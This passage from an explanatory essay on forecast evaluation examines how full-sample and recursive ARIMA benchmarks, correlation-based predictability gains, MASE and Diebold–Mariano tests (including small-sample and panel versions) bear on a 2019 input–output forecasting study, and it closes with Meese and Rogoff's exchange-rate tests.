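The recursive ARIMA models in the 2019 study were fitted to four changes for their first forecast and 13 for their last, so their disadvantage was probably much larger in the early years. Extreme predictor values, such as those in a series that includes a financial crash, add to the problem. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations, estimation added much more to prediction error when predictors had frequent extreme values than when they were normally distributed.

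An autoregression also breaks the assumption that the predictors are independent of past noise, because its predictors are past values of the series. Ing and Sin (2006), in *On prediction errors in regression models with nonstationary regressors*, studied a case that includes the random walk. For a random walk, estimating the coefficient on the last value instead of setting it to 1 raises the expected squared error by about $2s^2/T$ in long samples, twice what the simple formula gives for one parameter.

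### What the benchmark gains from later years

Klimek and colleagues overstated their ARIMA benchmark's advantage when they wrote that it had "access to the full information of the timeseries". A method with full access to the steel data would predict exactly 117 for 2008. The full-sample AR(1) predicts 110.3, because data from later years can affect its forecasts only through two numbers, $c$ and $\phi$, which describe how the series behaved on average and don't record individual years.

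It is possible to calculate how far an outcome shifts its own prediction. Each observation has a leverage *h* between 0 and 1, which is the weight of the outcome in its own fitted value. If the researcher drops the observation and refits the model, the error changes from $e$ to

$$\frac{e}{1-h}$$

For steel in 2008, the leverage *h* is 0.12, and the error grows from 6.7 to 7.6 when that year is left out of the fit. Including the 2008 outcome had raised the prediction for that year by 0.9 points, but most of the error remained. Leverage averages $k/T$ across the fitted observations, which is 0.14 with two parameters and 14 changes.

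Leverage can be much higher in an unusual year. For example, an AR(1) for changes, without a constant, might be fitted to 13 pairs of successive changes in which one predictor is a crash of −10 and the other 12 are each 2 or −2. The leverage of the outcome that follows the crash is 100/(100 + 12 × 4), or 0.68, so this one outcome largely determines the coefficient. The in-sample error for that year is only a third of what it would be if the researcher left the pair out. For a sector that crashed in 2009, the benchmark has this advantage in 2010, which was also the year of the input–output model's largest gain. Estimation error in the benchmark is therefore unlikely to explain that gain, although the moving-average term in an ARIMA(1,1,1) complicates the calculation.

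### What least squares guarantees

The formulas above describe averages over many possible samples. Least squares also gives a guarantee for the one sample the researcher has. Let $x_t$ hold the predictors for date *t*, such as a 1 for the constant and last year's value, and let $\beta$ be any fixed set of parameters. The total squared error is

$$L(\beta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-x_t'\beta)^2$$

Write $\hat\beta$ for the least-squares parameters from the full sample. At the minimum, the errors have zero total product with every predictor, so expanding the square leaves no cross term:

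$$L(\beta)=L(\hat\beta)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[x_t'(\beta-\hat\beta)\right]^2$$

The last sum cannot be negative, so no other fixed parameters for the same model can have a lower total squared error over the fitted dates than the fitted parameters. This includes the true parameters, if they exist. The result holds for any noise, even if the model is wrong.

Researchers in online learning, who study algorithms that update after every observation, use this best fixed fit as a yardstick. *Online Learning for Time Series Prediction* (Anava, Hazan and colleagues, 2013) defines an algorithm's regret as its total loss minus that of the best fixed coefficients in hindsight for an ARMA model, which is ARIMA without the differencing. Under the paper's assumptions, one of its algorithms has a regret for squared errors that grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of *T*. The average regret per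 forecast therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, which agrees with the simple formulas, where hindsight helps much more in a short series than in a long one.

A recursive benchmark has different parameters every year, so the guarantee for fixed parameters does not cover it directly. Another step does. Let $S_t$ be the lowest total squared error that fixed parameters can achieve on the first *t* observations. When a new observation arrives, this total rises by $e_t^2/(1+g_t)$, where $e_t$ is the recursive forecast error and $g_t$, which is never negative, reflects the uncertainty in the estimated parameters. The rise is therefore never larger than $e_t^2$. Suppose the test covers every date after *M*, and let $r_t$ be the full-sample benchmark's errors. Then

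$$\sum_{t>M}e_t^2\;\ge\;S_T-S_M\;\ge\;\sum_{t>M}r_t^2$$

The second inequality holds because the full-sample fit has a total error of $S_T$, at least $S_M$ of which falls on the first *M* observations. For the steel index in 2007–2010, the three quantities are 82.5, 70.2 and 53.8.

A full-sample autoregression fitted by least squares therefore never has a higher MSE over the test period than the same autoregression refitted recursively, so a candidate that beats the full-sample version must also beat the recursive one. This is true even if the series has a structural break, as long as the test uses one-step forecasts and runs to the end of the sample. The recursive forecast can still be closer in single years. For 2009, the recursive steel forecast missed by 0.7 and the full-sample prediction by 1.1. ARIMA models with moving-average terms are not linear in their parameters, so their full-sample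 versions only tend to have a lower MSE.

### Where the guarantee ends

Over all the fitted dates together, least squares has an RMSE at least as low as any fixed parameters would give, but it may do worse over the test dates alone. For example, an AR(1) with $\phi=0$ and $c=113.5$ predicts 113.5 every year. Over 2007–2010, its RMSE is 3.0, lower than the full-sample benchmark's 3.7. Over all nine years that an AR(1) can predict, its RMSE is 6.7, higher than the benchmark's 5.6.

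Parameters that change over time can also do better than a single set fitted to all the data. *Weighted Last-Step Min-Max Algorithm with Improved Sub-Logarithmic Regret* (2013) describes the extreme case, where a separate set of parameters for each date reduces every error to zero. With $c=0$, a coefficient of 117/109 reproduces steel output for 2008 exactly, and 113/117 does the same for 2009. Nobody could choose these values in advance, but a forecaster can adapt to changes by giving recent data more weight.

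Suppose a sector's output rises by 6 points a year for six years and then stops growing for six years. The table shows three versions of the average-change rule in the years without growth.

| Benchmark | Forecast changes | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 years | 3 every year | 9.0 |
| Recursive average | 6, 5.1, 4.5, 4, 3.6, 3.3 | 20.4 |
| Average of the last two years | 6, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5 |

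The full-sample average necessarily has a lower MSE than the recursive one, but it has a higher MSE than a two-year rolling average that uses no later data. This is because its single parameter is a compromise between two periods and fits neither period well. A candidate that carried forward 60 per cent of the last change, much as the one-sector input–output model does, would have an MSE of about 2.2. It would easily beat the full-sample benchmark, but only because it reacts quickly to the last change.

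Anava and colleagues found a similar advantage in simulations where the true coefficients drifted slowly from one set of values to another. Their updating algorithms clearly outperformed a standard method that assumed constant coefficients and re-estimated them from all past data at every step.

The coefficients are also fitted for only one horizon. For this reason, the software package in *onlineforecast* (2021) fits a separate set for each horizon. Applying the full-sample steel AR(1) twice to predict two years ahead gives an RMSE of 6.3. Always predicting the average of those outcomes, which is an AR(1) with $\phi=0$, gives an RMSE of 5.7. The fitted coefficient of 0.467 implies that 22 per cent of a deviation from the long-run level remains after two years, but in these data a high year tended to be followed by a low one two years later.

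The ranking can also reverse if the test uses a different score from the one the fit optimizes. Least squares minimizes each sector's squared errors over time, but Klimek and colleagues scored the correlation across sectors within a year. If three sectors grow by 1, 2 and 3, forecasts of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 have small errors but a correlation of −1, while forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 have much larger errors but a correlation of 1. A full-sample fit therefore has no guaranteed advantage in the 2019 study's test, although better estimates of each sector's behaviour would normally help.

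Finally, a benchmark fitted to all the data can still be poor if the type of model doesn't suit the data. If output grows by exactly 5 points a year for 15 years, the best constant forecast of its level has an RMSE of 21.6 even with all the data, while a forecast that repeats the last change makes no errors from the third year on. A random walk without drift has no parameters to fit, so using the full sample doesn't improve its forecasts.

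### American predictability before and after 1985

American data contain a break like the one in the invented sector. Growth and inflation became much steadier in the mid-1980s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, show that most of the measured predictability of these series comes from the years before this change.

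They used 131 monthly series to forecast nine of them from 1970 to 2003. One of their methods was a factor model, which adds a few common trends extracted from all 131 series to an autoregression. They also examined the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepared for policy meetings from 1975 to 1999. The table gives the ratio of each method's MSE to that of a naive forecast based on the average past change, so a value below 1 means the method beat the naive forecast.

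| Forecast one year ahead | Whole period | Before 1985 | From 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model, consumer price inflation | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| Factor model, industrial production | 0.63 | 0.43 | 1.22 |
| Factor model, payroll employment | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Federal Reserve staff, inflation | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.18 |
| Federal Reserve staff, output | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

Over the whole period, the factor model's MSE for consumer price inflation was 40 per cent lower than the naive forecast's, but from 1985 on it was 32 per cent higher. The whole-period figure looks good because the volatile early years dominate it. The naive forecast's MSE was 9.43 in 1971–84 and 1.57 in 1985–2002, so the first 14 of the 32 years account for more than four fifths of its total squared error.

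The factor model can rank lower against the naive forecast even when its own errors shrink. Its MSE for inflation fell by half, from about 4.1 to 2.1, but the naive forecast improved far more. Employment was an exception and remained predictable.

D'Agostino and colleagues refitted their models on rolling ten-year windows, so they did not test a full-sample benchmark. Their results still show how such a benchmark could be too easy to beat. Like the MSE, least squares gives large errors heavy weight, so parameters fitted to the whole period would mainly describe the volatile years. Some relationships also changed. Before 1985, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates was among the best predictors of real activity. Its correlation with personal income over the business cycle and longer periods was around 0.5, but later fell to about −0.2. A coefficient fitted to both periods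 would average over this change. After 1985, a candidate might beat such a benchmark and still be no better than a naive forecast.

### What a win or a loss implies

If a candidate beats a full-sample benchmark, the benchmark's estimation error is unlikely to be the reason, because its parameters were fitted to data that include the test years. The inequality above rules out this explanation for a least-squares autoregression scored by MSE, but the explanation is only less likely for the 2019 study's ARIMA models and correlation score.

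A candidate may beat the benchmark for other reasons. The benchmark may lack a drift, or its fixed parameters may average over a break, and fitting a poorly chosen model to more data does not correct these faults. The candidate may also have been lucky.

A loss is weak evidence against the candidate, since even a forecast using the true parameters would be expected to lose. The researcher can compare the candidate with a recursive benchmark instead, or adjust the benchmark's in-sample MSE to remove its advantage. With two parameters and 14 changes, the simple formulas give an adjustment factor of 1.14/0.86, or 1.33. The Akaike penalty, which Diebold recommends to offset the effect of fitting, is also 1.33. Multiplying by this factor raises the benchmark's expected MSE from $0.86s^2$ to $1.14s^2$, which puts a candidate at $1.1s^2$ slightly ahead. For short autoregressions, the simple formulas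 are rough, and so is this adjustment.

To treat a win as strong evidence, we must also assume that only the benchmark benefited from the test years. But a candidate with no fitted parameters can benefit from them too. After a drop in output, the input–output equation forecasts a further fall if the researcher treats the drop as lasting, and a rebound if the drop is treated as temporary. A researcher who tries both versions on 2003–2014 and publishes the better one has used the test years to choose the direction of the forecasts.

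Klimek and colleagues' article gives no indication that they chose between versions in this way. But they designed their model after the crisis, and their introduction presents the slow recovery as a puzzle to explain, so a model in which shocks persist was a natural response. The candidate's input–output tables, released in 2016, may also contain later revisions. The formulas for the benchmark's advantage depend on its number of parameters, but design choices and data revisions have no such count, so nobody can calculate how much they helped the candidate.

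## What the predictability gain measures and how to test it

Klimek and colleagues scored their input–output model by its predictability gain over an ARIMA benchmark. For country $c$ and year $t$, this is

$$PG(c,t)=r_{\text{candidate}}(c,t)-r_{\text{ARIMA}}(c,t)$$

Each $r$ is a Pearson correlation across the country's sectors and lies between −1 and 1, so the gain lies between −2 and 2. A gain of 100 per cent could mean that the candidate's correlation was 0.9 and the benchmark's was −0.1. The gain does not measure how much smaller the candidate's errors were.

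Equal gains can also represent very unequal improvements. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation between sectors that a linear function of the forecasts accounts for. Rises from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.79 to 0.99 both count as a gain of 0.2 in the average, but the first increases that share from 0 to 4 per cent and the second from 62 to 98 per cent.

### What a correlation leaves out

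Suppose output in four sectors falls by 8, 6, 4 and 2 points, and a model forecasts rises of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1, because each extra point in the forecast goes with a fall that is 2 points smaller. Yet the model missed the recession in every sector, and its RMSE is 7.6, compared with 5.5 for a forecast of no change. A correlation ignores a constant bias because it subtracts the average from both forecasts and outcomes, and it also ignores a wrong scale.

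Sector size affects the correlation because the article's formulas use changes in the amount of output, not percentage changes, and a large sector usually has large changes. Suppose a country's biggest sector grows by 100 while four small ones change by 1, −1, 2 and −2. A model forecasts 80 for the big sector and −1, 1, −2 and 2 for the others. The forecasts have the wrong sign for all four small sectors, and their correlation with the actual changes is −1 across those four but 0.997 across all five.

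The article is also unclear about which correlation it uses. One sentence describes the correlation between actual and predicted changes in output, and the next refers to the correlation between predicted output and output itself. The choice matters a great deal, as this example of an invented country shows.

| Sector | Last year | This year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 500 | 490 | 510 |
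| Machinery | 200 | 210 | 190 |
| Textiles | 100 | 104 | 97 |
| Glass | 50 | 48 | 52 |

The forecast has the wrong direction of change for every sector, and its correlation with the outcomes across the four changes is −0.998. The correlation across the four levels of output is still 0.998, because construction is much bigger than glass in any year.

The published results almost certainly refer to changes in output, because the recursive ARIMA models' average correlation fell to around zero after 2008. An ARIMA(1,1,1) forecast starts from last year's output, so the correlation in levels could fall that far only if the forecasts were no longer higher for larger sectors.

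### Errors relative to a benchmark

The relative RMSE, 0.6 in the steel example, is the candidate's RMSE divided by the benchmark's. Unlike a correlation, it gets worse when forecasts are biased or too large. But if a researcher pools the errors of many sectors, the large sectors still dominate the result, and squaring the errors increases their influence.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) deals with size by comparing each error with the usual movement of the series. The numerator is the average absolute error over the $n$ test dates. The denominator is the average absolute change over the $T$ observations in the training data, which is also the random walk's average error there:

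$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

From 2001 to 2006, steel output moved by an average of 7 points a year. The candidate's average absolute error over the next four years was 2.5 points, so its MASE is 0.36. The random walk's error was 4.5 points, so its MASE is 0.64. The random walk scores below 1 because steel output moved less in the test years than in the training years. A MASE below 1 therefore does not prove that a model beat the random walk during the test, and researchers should report the random walk's own MASE alongside it. The measure also becomes unstable if a series hardly moved in the training years, because the denominator is then close to zero.

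These measures can rank two forecasts differently. In the next example, "the usual change" means the average absolute change in the training data.

| Sector | Usual change | Actual change | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 10 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Machinery | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Textiles | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Glass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Forecast A is exact for the three small sectors but misses construction by 8, while Forecast B is exact only for construction.

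| Measure | Forecast A | Forecast B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across sectors | 0.99 | 0.96 | A |
| RMSE relative to no change | 0.39 | 0.23 | B |
| MASE, averaged over sectors | 0.20 | 1.63 | A |

Forecast B is excellent by relative RMSE, with an error 77 per cent below that of the no-change forecast, but its MASE is slightly worse than the no-change forecast's 1.50. A finance ministry that needs the national total should prefer B, and an association of glassmakers should prefer A. The 2019 study reports only correlations, so its readers cannot tell whether its model would have served either group better than an ARIMA model.

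### Forty-three countries and one world economy

Klimek and colleagues ran their *t* tests on the average gain across countries in each year and across all country-years together. A *t* statistic is the average divided by its standard error, and the ordinary formula for the standard error assumes independent observations. The article gives no *t* statistics, but a *p*-value of $10^{-46}$ with 430 country-years corresponds to a statistic of about 16, and $10^{-12}$ with 516 country-years corresponds to about 7.3.

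The gains of different countries in the same year are unlikely to be independent. The 2009 crash hit all 43 economies, and it entered the training data of every recursive ARIMA model at the same time. If the gains of any two countries in a year have a correlation of $\rho$, and different years are independent, the correct standard error for $N$ countries is larger than the ordinary one by a factor of

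$$\sqrt{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With 43 countries and a correlation of 0.3 between their gains, the factor is 3.7, so the statistic of 16 falls to 4.4 and the statistic of 7.3 falls to 2.0. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because the article does not report this correlation.

The threshold for significance also rises, because the evidence now comes from 10 separate years in the recursive test and 12 in the full-sample test. At the 5 per cent level, the thresholds are about 2.26 and 2.20. The win over the full-sample ARIMA, which was meant to be the harder test, would no longer be significant, nor would it be at any correlation above about 0.24. The win over the recursive ARIMA would remain significant even if all 43 countries had identical gains within each year, which would give a statistic of about 2.5.

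That calculation still assumes that the gains are independent from one year to the next. In the recursive test, the large gains came in one long run after 2008, so there are even fewer independent observations.

A more basic problem with the separate tests for each year is that each year contains only one draw of whatever shock the countries shared. Adding countries makes the estimate of that shock's effect more precise, but it cannot show whether the candidate would also beat the benchmark in a year with a different shock.

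### The Diebold–Mariano test

In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard method for testing a difference in accuracy, which starts from how much the two forecasts' accuracy differs in each period. Diebold explains the need for it with two sets of inflation forecasts. The forecasts from a survey had an MSE of 1.80, and those from bond prices had an MSE of 1.92. The survey forecasts were more accurate in this sample, but one set had to be, even if the two would be equally accurate in the long run.

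For each date, the researcher calculates the loss differential, here the benchmark's loss minus the candidate's. The loss can be the squared error or any other penalty. The test statistic is the average differential $\bar d$ divided by its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}$$

$T$ is now the number of forecasts, and $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the long-run variance of the differentials, allowing for correlation between dates. If both forecasts have the same expected loss, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

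In the steel example, the squared errors differ by 15, 39, 7 and 3, an average of 16. If these differences are independent over time, $\hat\sigma$ is 13.96 and the statistic is 2.29. The normal distribution gives a *p*-value of 0.02, but the normal approximation is unreliable with only four forecasts.

The same statistic can be calculated for the predictability gain. If a model's loss is defined as 1 minus its correlation, the gain is the loss differential.

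The Diebold-Mariano test assumes only that the loss differential is covariance stationary, meaning that its mean and variance are finite and constant and the covariance between two dates depends only on how far apart they are. It assumes nothing about where the forecasts came from, so it works for forecasts from surveys, expert judgment and proprietary models. Diebold stresses that he and Mariano designed it to compare forecasts, not models. Comparing models through their forecasts takes further assumptions, particularly when one model is a special case of the other.

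The forecast errors themselves need not be stationary. Two forecasters who use much the same information tend to be surprised by the same events, and the shared part of their losses cancels in the differential. Diebold recommends checking the assumption by plotting the differentials and testing them for trends and breaks.

The 2019 study would have trouble passing such a check. The gain over the recursive ARIMA was small before the crisis and large afterwards, which does not look like variation around a constant mean. The benchmark also changed as its training data grew from four yearly changes to 13. Diebold thinks such drift may be small enough to ignore, because estimates settle down as data accumulate. But in series this short, estimation error falls so steeply that the benchmark should have become much harder to beat over the test period even without a crisis.

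The Diebold–Mariano test is equivalent to regressing the loss differential on a constant and testing whether the constant is zero, so a researcher can extend it by adding other variables, such as an indicator for recessions and recoveries. This would suit these data because it would distinguish a model that forecasts better in general from one that forecasts better only after a crash.

### Corrections for short samples and long horizons

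In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) describe the usual small-sample correction, which dates from 1997. For forecasts $h$ periods ahead, it multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

and compares the result with Student's *t* distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom. For the four steel forecasts, the factor is 0.87 and the statistic drops from 2.29 to 1.98. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.18. The *p*-value is now 0.14, so the candidate's 40 per cent lower RMSE could easily be luck.

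Forecasts more than one period ahead bring another complication. Two three-year-ahead forecasts, one for 2009 and one for 2010, both miss a surprise that happens in 2008, so their errors are related even if the forecasts are as good as possible. Errors from optimal forecasts can be correlated up to $h-1$ periods apart. Diebold and Mariano therefore estimated the long-run variance from the ordinary variance $\hat\gamma_0$ and the covariances $\hat\gamma_j$ between differentials $j$ periods apart:

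$$\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

In a short sample, this estimate can be negative. If the four steel differentials had come from three-year-ahead forecasts, the formula would give 195 − 56.5 − 145 = −6.5, and there would be no standard error to divide by. Harvey and colleagues found in simulations that the estimate is negative about 20 per cent of the time with 16 forecasts made six periods ahead, and more than 40 per cent with eight. They list several published studies that ran the test with fewer than 25 forecasts made six or more periods ahead.

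Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and so automatically rejects equal accuracy. This is harmless if negative estimates almost never occur, but with eight forecasts it would produce many false findings. Among the alternatives that Harvey and colleagues compared, a test by Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone was the most reliable for multi-step forecasts. It keeps the variance estimate positive and uses larger critical values.

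Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, explain where those critical values come from. The normal threshold of 1.96 treats the estimated long-run variance as if it were the true one. With 40 forecasts, that estimate is itself very uncertain. Fixed-smoothing methods build the uncertainty into the threshold. One version gives covariances between differentials up to $M$ periods apart steadily declining weights, and its 5 per cent threshold depends on the ratio $b=M/T$:

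$$1.96+2.97b+0.42b^2-0.53b^3$$

A larger $M$ captures more of the correlation over time but raises the threshold, so the test gives fewer false alarms and misses more real differences.

Coroneo and Iacone applied these methods to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey, using a random walk as the benchmark. For forecasts of the current quarter's unemployment rate over 2007–2016, the original test gave a statistic of 2.83. Allowing for correlation over time reduced it to 1.81, which is not significant even at the 10 per cent level. The original test assumes that differentials for current-quarter forecasts are uncorrelated, but successive differentials had a correlation of 0.67. Most of this correlation came from the random walk, whose errors had a correlation of 0.70 from one quarter to the next, compared with 0.26 for the survey's.

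*ForeComp*, a software package by Shin and Schor (2026), makes it easy to see how much a conclusion depends on the choice of test. They compare the survey's current-quarter forecasts of American output growth with a no-change forecast over the same 40 quarters. Three standard versions of the Diebold–Mariano test reject equal accuracy, with statistics of 2.79, 2.76 and 2.24. Four fixed-smoothing versions, designed for small samples, do not reject it, with statistics between 1.83 and 2.26. The 2.26 falls short even though a standard version rejects at 2.24, because that test uses $M=9$, which raises its threshold to 2.64. Shin and Schor recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing results when the two groups disagree, because in their simulations the standard versions rejected true null hypotheses far too often in short samples.

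These methods would matter for a pattern like the one in the 2019 study. Suppose the gain, averaged over countries, was 0 in each of the first five years and 1 in each of the last five. The 1997 correction gives a statistic of 3.0, well above its threshold of 2.26. With $M=3$, the fixed-smoothing test gives 2.1, below its threshold of 2.87. The second result is more sensible, since a single jump in ten years is one event.

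### When the differentials are too persistent

Even fixed-smoothing tests fail if the loss differential changes slowly enough. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2025) simulated forecast comparisons over 50 dates. They controlled the differential's persistence through a predictor that only one of the two forecasts used. When the two forecasts were equally accurate and the predictor had no correlation over time, a test with $M=7$ wrongly found a difference 5 per cent of the time, as it should. That rate rose to 23 per cent when the correlation between successive values of the predictor was 0.9, and to 71 per cent when it was 0.99.

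Persistence also makes real differences harder to detect. In the simulations where one forecast was better by a fixed amount, the same test detected the difference 82 per cent of the time without persistence and only 9 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.8.

Naive benchmarks are especially prone to this because they can stay wrong in the same direction for years. Coroneo and Iacone compared an AR(1) forecast of euro-area inflation with the average inflation rate of the previous ten years, using data from 2010 to 2020, when inflation was mostly low. Two quarters ahead, the average's MSE was 1.02 and the AR(1)'s was 0.35. With $M=6$ the statistic is 1.92, below the threshold of 2.37, so the difference is not significant even though the benchmark's MSE is nearly three times as large. Smaller values of $M$ make the difference significant, but they are also the most likely to produce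 false findings when the differentials are persistent. Coroneo and Iacone point out the perverse result that it may be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor benchmark than that it beats one that is nearly as good. They suggest first running a unit root test on the differentials to check whether they wander without returning to a fixed average.

A non-significant result can also reflect a lack of data. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two types of neural network with a no-change forecast of the S&P 500 share index over 966 trading days. The no-change forecast had slightly smaller errors than both, with corrected Diebold–Mariano statistics of 1.35 and 1.15. The paper concludes that the test period was too short to demonstrate a difference of that size in either direction, not that the networks are as accurate as the benchmark.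 Ten annual observations are certainly too few to demonstrate a small difference as well.

### Tests for many countries at once

Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, extended the Diebold–Mariano approach to two forecasters who each make forecasts for many countries. They describe the loss differential of country $i$ in year $t$ as

$$d_{it}=\mu_i+\lambda_i'f_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

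The first term is the lasting difference in accuracy for that country, which is what the test examines. The second contains shocks $f_t$ common to all countries, such as a financial crisis, and each country's sensitivity $\lambda_i$ to them. The third is the remainder, which may still be correlated between neighbours.

Correlation between neighbours fades with distance, so its effect on the average shrinks as the number of countries grows. A common shock does not average out, however many countries the researcher adds. Akgun and colleagues' most widely applicable test deals with both. In effect, it first averages the differentials over all countries in each year and then runs a Diebold–Mariano test on the yearly averages:

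$$\bar d_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_{it}, \qquad S=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average of the yearly values $\bar d_t$, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is their long-run variance. The researcher does not need to know which countries are linked or how strongly, because the variation in the yearly averages already reflects those links.

To check the tests, Akgun and colleagues simulated equally accurate forecasters facing two common shocks. A test at the 5 per cent level should then find a difference in accuracy in 5 per cent of samples. The table shows how often two of the tests found one.

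| Countries | Periods | Pooled test assuming independence | Test based on period averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 48% | 10% |
| 50 | 10 | 72% | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 80% | 8% |
| 50 | 100 | 73% | 5% |

The second row is closest to the 2019 study's 43 countries and ten years. A test that assumed independence found a difference that did not exist in almost three quarters of samples. Adding countries raised that rate, and having ten times as many periods did not lower it. A test that allowed only for correlation between neighbours gave false findings in about 25 to 59 per cent of samples. With ten periods, the test on period averages gave only slightly too many false findings, mostly because it used the normal distribution. Using Student's *t* instead would largely correct that.

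In these simulations, two countries' differentials had a correlation of roughly 0.6. With that correlation and 50 countries, the formula for the inflated standard error predicts false findings in 72 per cent of samples, as in the table. With the illustrative correlation of 0.3 and 43 countries, it predicts about 60 per cent.

For real data, Akgun and colleagues recommend two checks before choosing the accuracy test. The researcher first tests whether the differentials are correlated across countries and, if they are, uses a statistical criterion to estimate the number of common shocks. The researcher then tests for correlation over time to determine whether the variance estimate has to include it.

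They followed this procedure to compare growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. Each summer, both organizations publish forecasts for the following year. In separate Diebold–Mariano tests for each country, the difference was significant at the 10 per cent level, for absolute or squared errors, in five countries: Belgium, Canada, Hungary, New Zealand and Spain. With 29 countries, chance alone would produce about three such results for each type of error. The loss differentials were clearly correlated across countries, and their main common component swung sharply in the financial crisis. For many countries, the OECD forecast better in 2008 and the IMF during the recovery.

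Over all countries and years, the two organizations were about equally accurate. The statistic for squared errors was −0.32 when the test assumed independence and −0.21 when it allowed for common shocks. Allowing for common shocks changed little here because there was hardly any difference in accuracy. It matters much more when a pooled test produces a very large statistic, as in the 2019 study.

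Differences in accuracy can cancel out in an average over all countries, so Akgun and colleagues also tested groups of countries. They found no significant difference in accuracy when they split the countries into the G7 and the rest. When an algorithm sorted the countries into two groups by the loss differentials themselves, every test rejected equal accuracy.

Later work by the same team shows that this last result is much weaker than it seems. An algorithm that puts the countries where the OECD did better in one group and those where the IMF did better in another will produce groups that differ, even if all the differences are luck. Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters*, found that tests which ignore this sorting step reject true hypotheses far too often. Their new test compares the observed difference with the difference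 that sorting would create by chance. A simpler remedy is to form the groups on one part of the sample and test them on another. This worked well in their simulations as long as relative accuracy was stable over time, but not after a break. The same caution applies to singling out 2010 in the 2019 study because that year had the largest gain.

The new test also assumes that forecasting models are refitted on a rolling window of fixed length. It would need a further correction for an expanding window, like the one used for the recursive ARIMA benchmark.

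Resampling is another way to allow for dependence. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a study of air pollution forecasts, builds its confidence intervals by randomly drawing whole countries in Europe and whole states in America, 2,000 times each. Drawing individual monitoring stations would have treated neighbouring stations as independent even though they share the same weather. For the 2019 study, the natural unit to draw would be the year, with all 43 countries kept together.

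Klimek and colleagues published the data behind their figures, including the gains for each country and year, so anyone can measure the correlation between countries and repeat the test on yearly averages. The repeated test would use 10 averages for the recursive benchmark and 12 for the full-sample one.

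## Exchange rates: models given future data that still lost to a random walk

Klimek and colleagues gave their benchmark data from later years. In the best-known test in exchange-rate economics, *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) instead gave later data to the structural models they were testing. These data were the actual values of money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which no forecaster could have had at the time. The models still failed to beat a forecast of no change.

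The major currencies had floated since March 1973, and by the end of the decade economists had several theories of what moved exchange rates. These theories fitted the data reasonably well in-sample. Meese and Rogoff tested whether the fit would hold in months left out of the estimation.

### Three theories in one equation

Meese and Rogoff treated the three theories they tested as special cases of one equation for $s$, the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency:

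$$s=a_0+a_1(m-m^*)+a_2(y-y^*)+a_3(r-r^*)+a_4(\pi-\pi^*)+a_5B+a_6B^*+u$$

Here $m$ is the logarithm of the money supply, $y$ the logarithm of real income, $r$ the short-term interest rate, $\pi$ expected long-run inflation and $B$ the accumulated trade balance. Asterisks mark the foreign country's variables, and $u$ is the unexplained part. In all three theories $a_1$ equals 1, so a 1 per cent rise in the American money supply relative to the foreign one raises the price of the foreign currency by 1 per cent if nothing else changes.

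The flexible-price model uses only money, income and interest rates. It assumes purchasing power parity, meaning the exchange rate always offsets differences in price levels between countries. The sticky-price model lets prices adjust slowly and adds expected inflation. The Hooper–Morton model also includes trade balances, because an unexpected trade balance may mean the long-run exchange rate has shifted.

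### Forecasts from 1976 to 1981

The test covered the dollar's rate against the mark, the yen and the pound, and a trade-weighted average of ten currencies. Meese and Rogoff first fitted each model to the 45 months up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added December, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this each month until June 1981. They call this method "rolling regressions", but the procedure they describe is recursive fitting.

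To forecast the exchange rate for November 1977, a structural model needs the money supply and the other inputs for that month. Meese and Rogoff used the actual figures, to answer the possible defence that the theories are right but their inputs are hard to predict. They were otherwise strict about excluding later data. They even avoided seasonally adjusted series, because the usual adjustment methods draw on later months. Instead, they re-estimated the seasonal pattern at each forecast origin.

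The table gives RMSEs, roughly in per cent, for versions of the models that use price levels instead of money supplies and incomes. Meese and Rogoff tried these versions because the demand for money had become unstable, and they report similar results for the main versions.

| Exchange rate and horizon | Random walk | Flexible-price | Sticky-price | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, 1 month | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
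| Mark, 12 months | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen, 1 month | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
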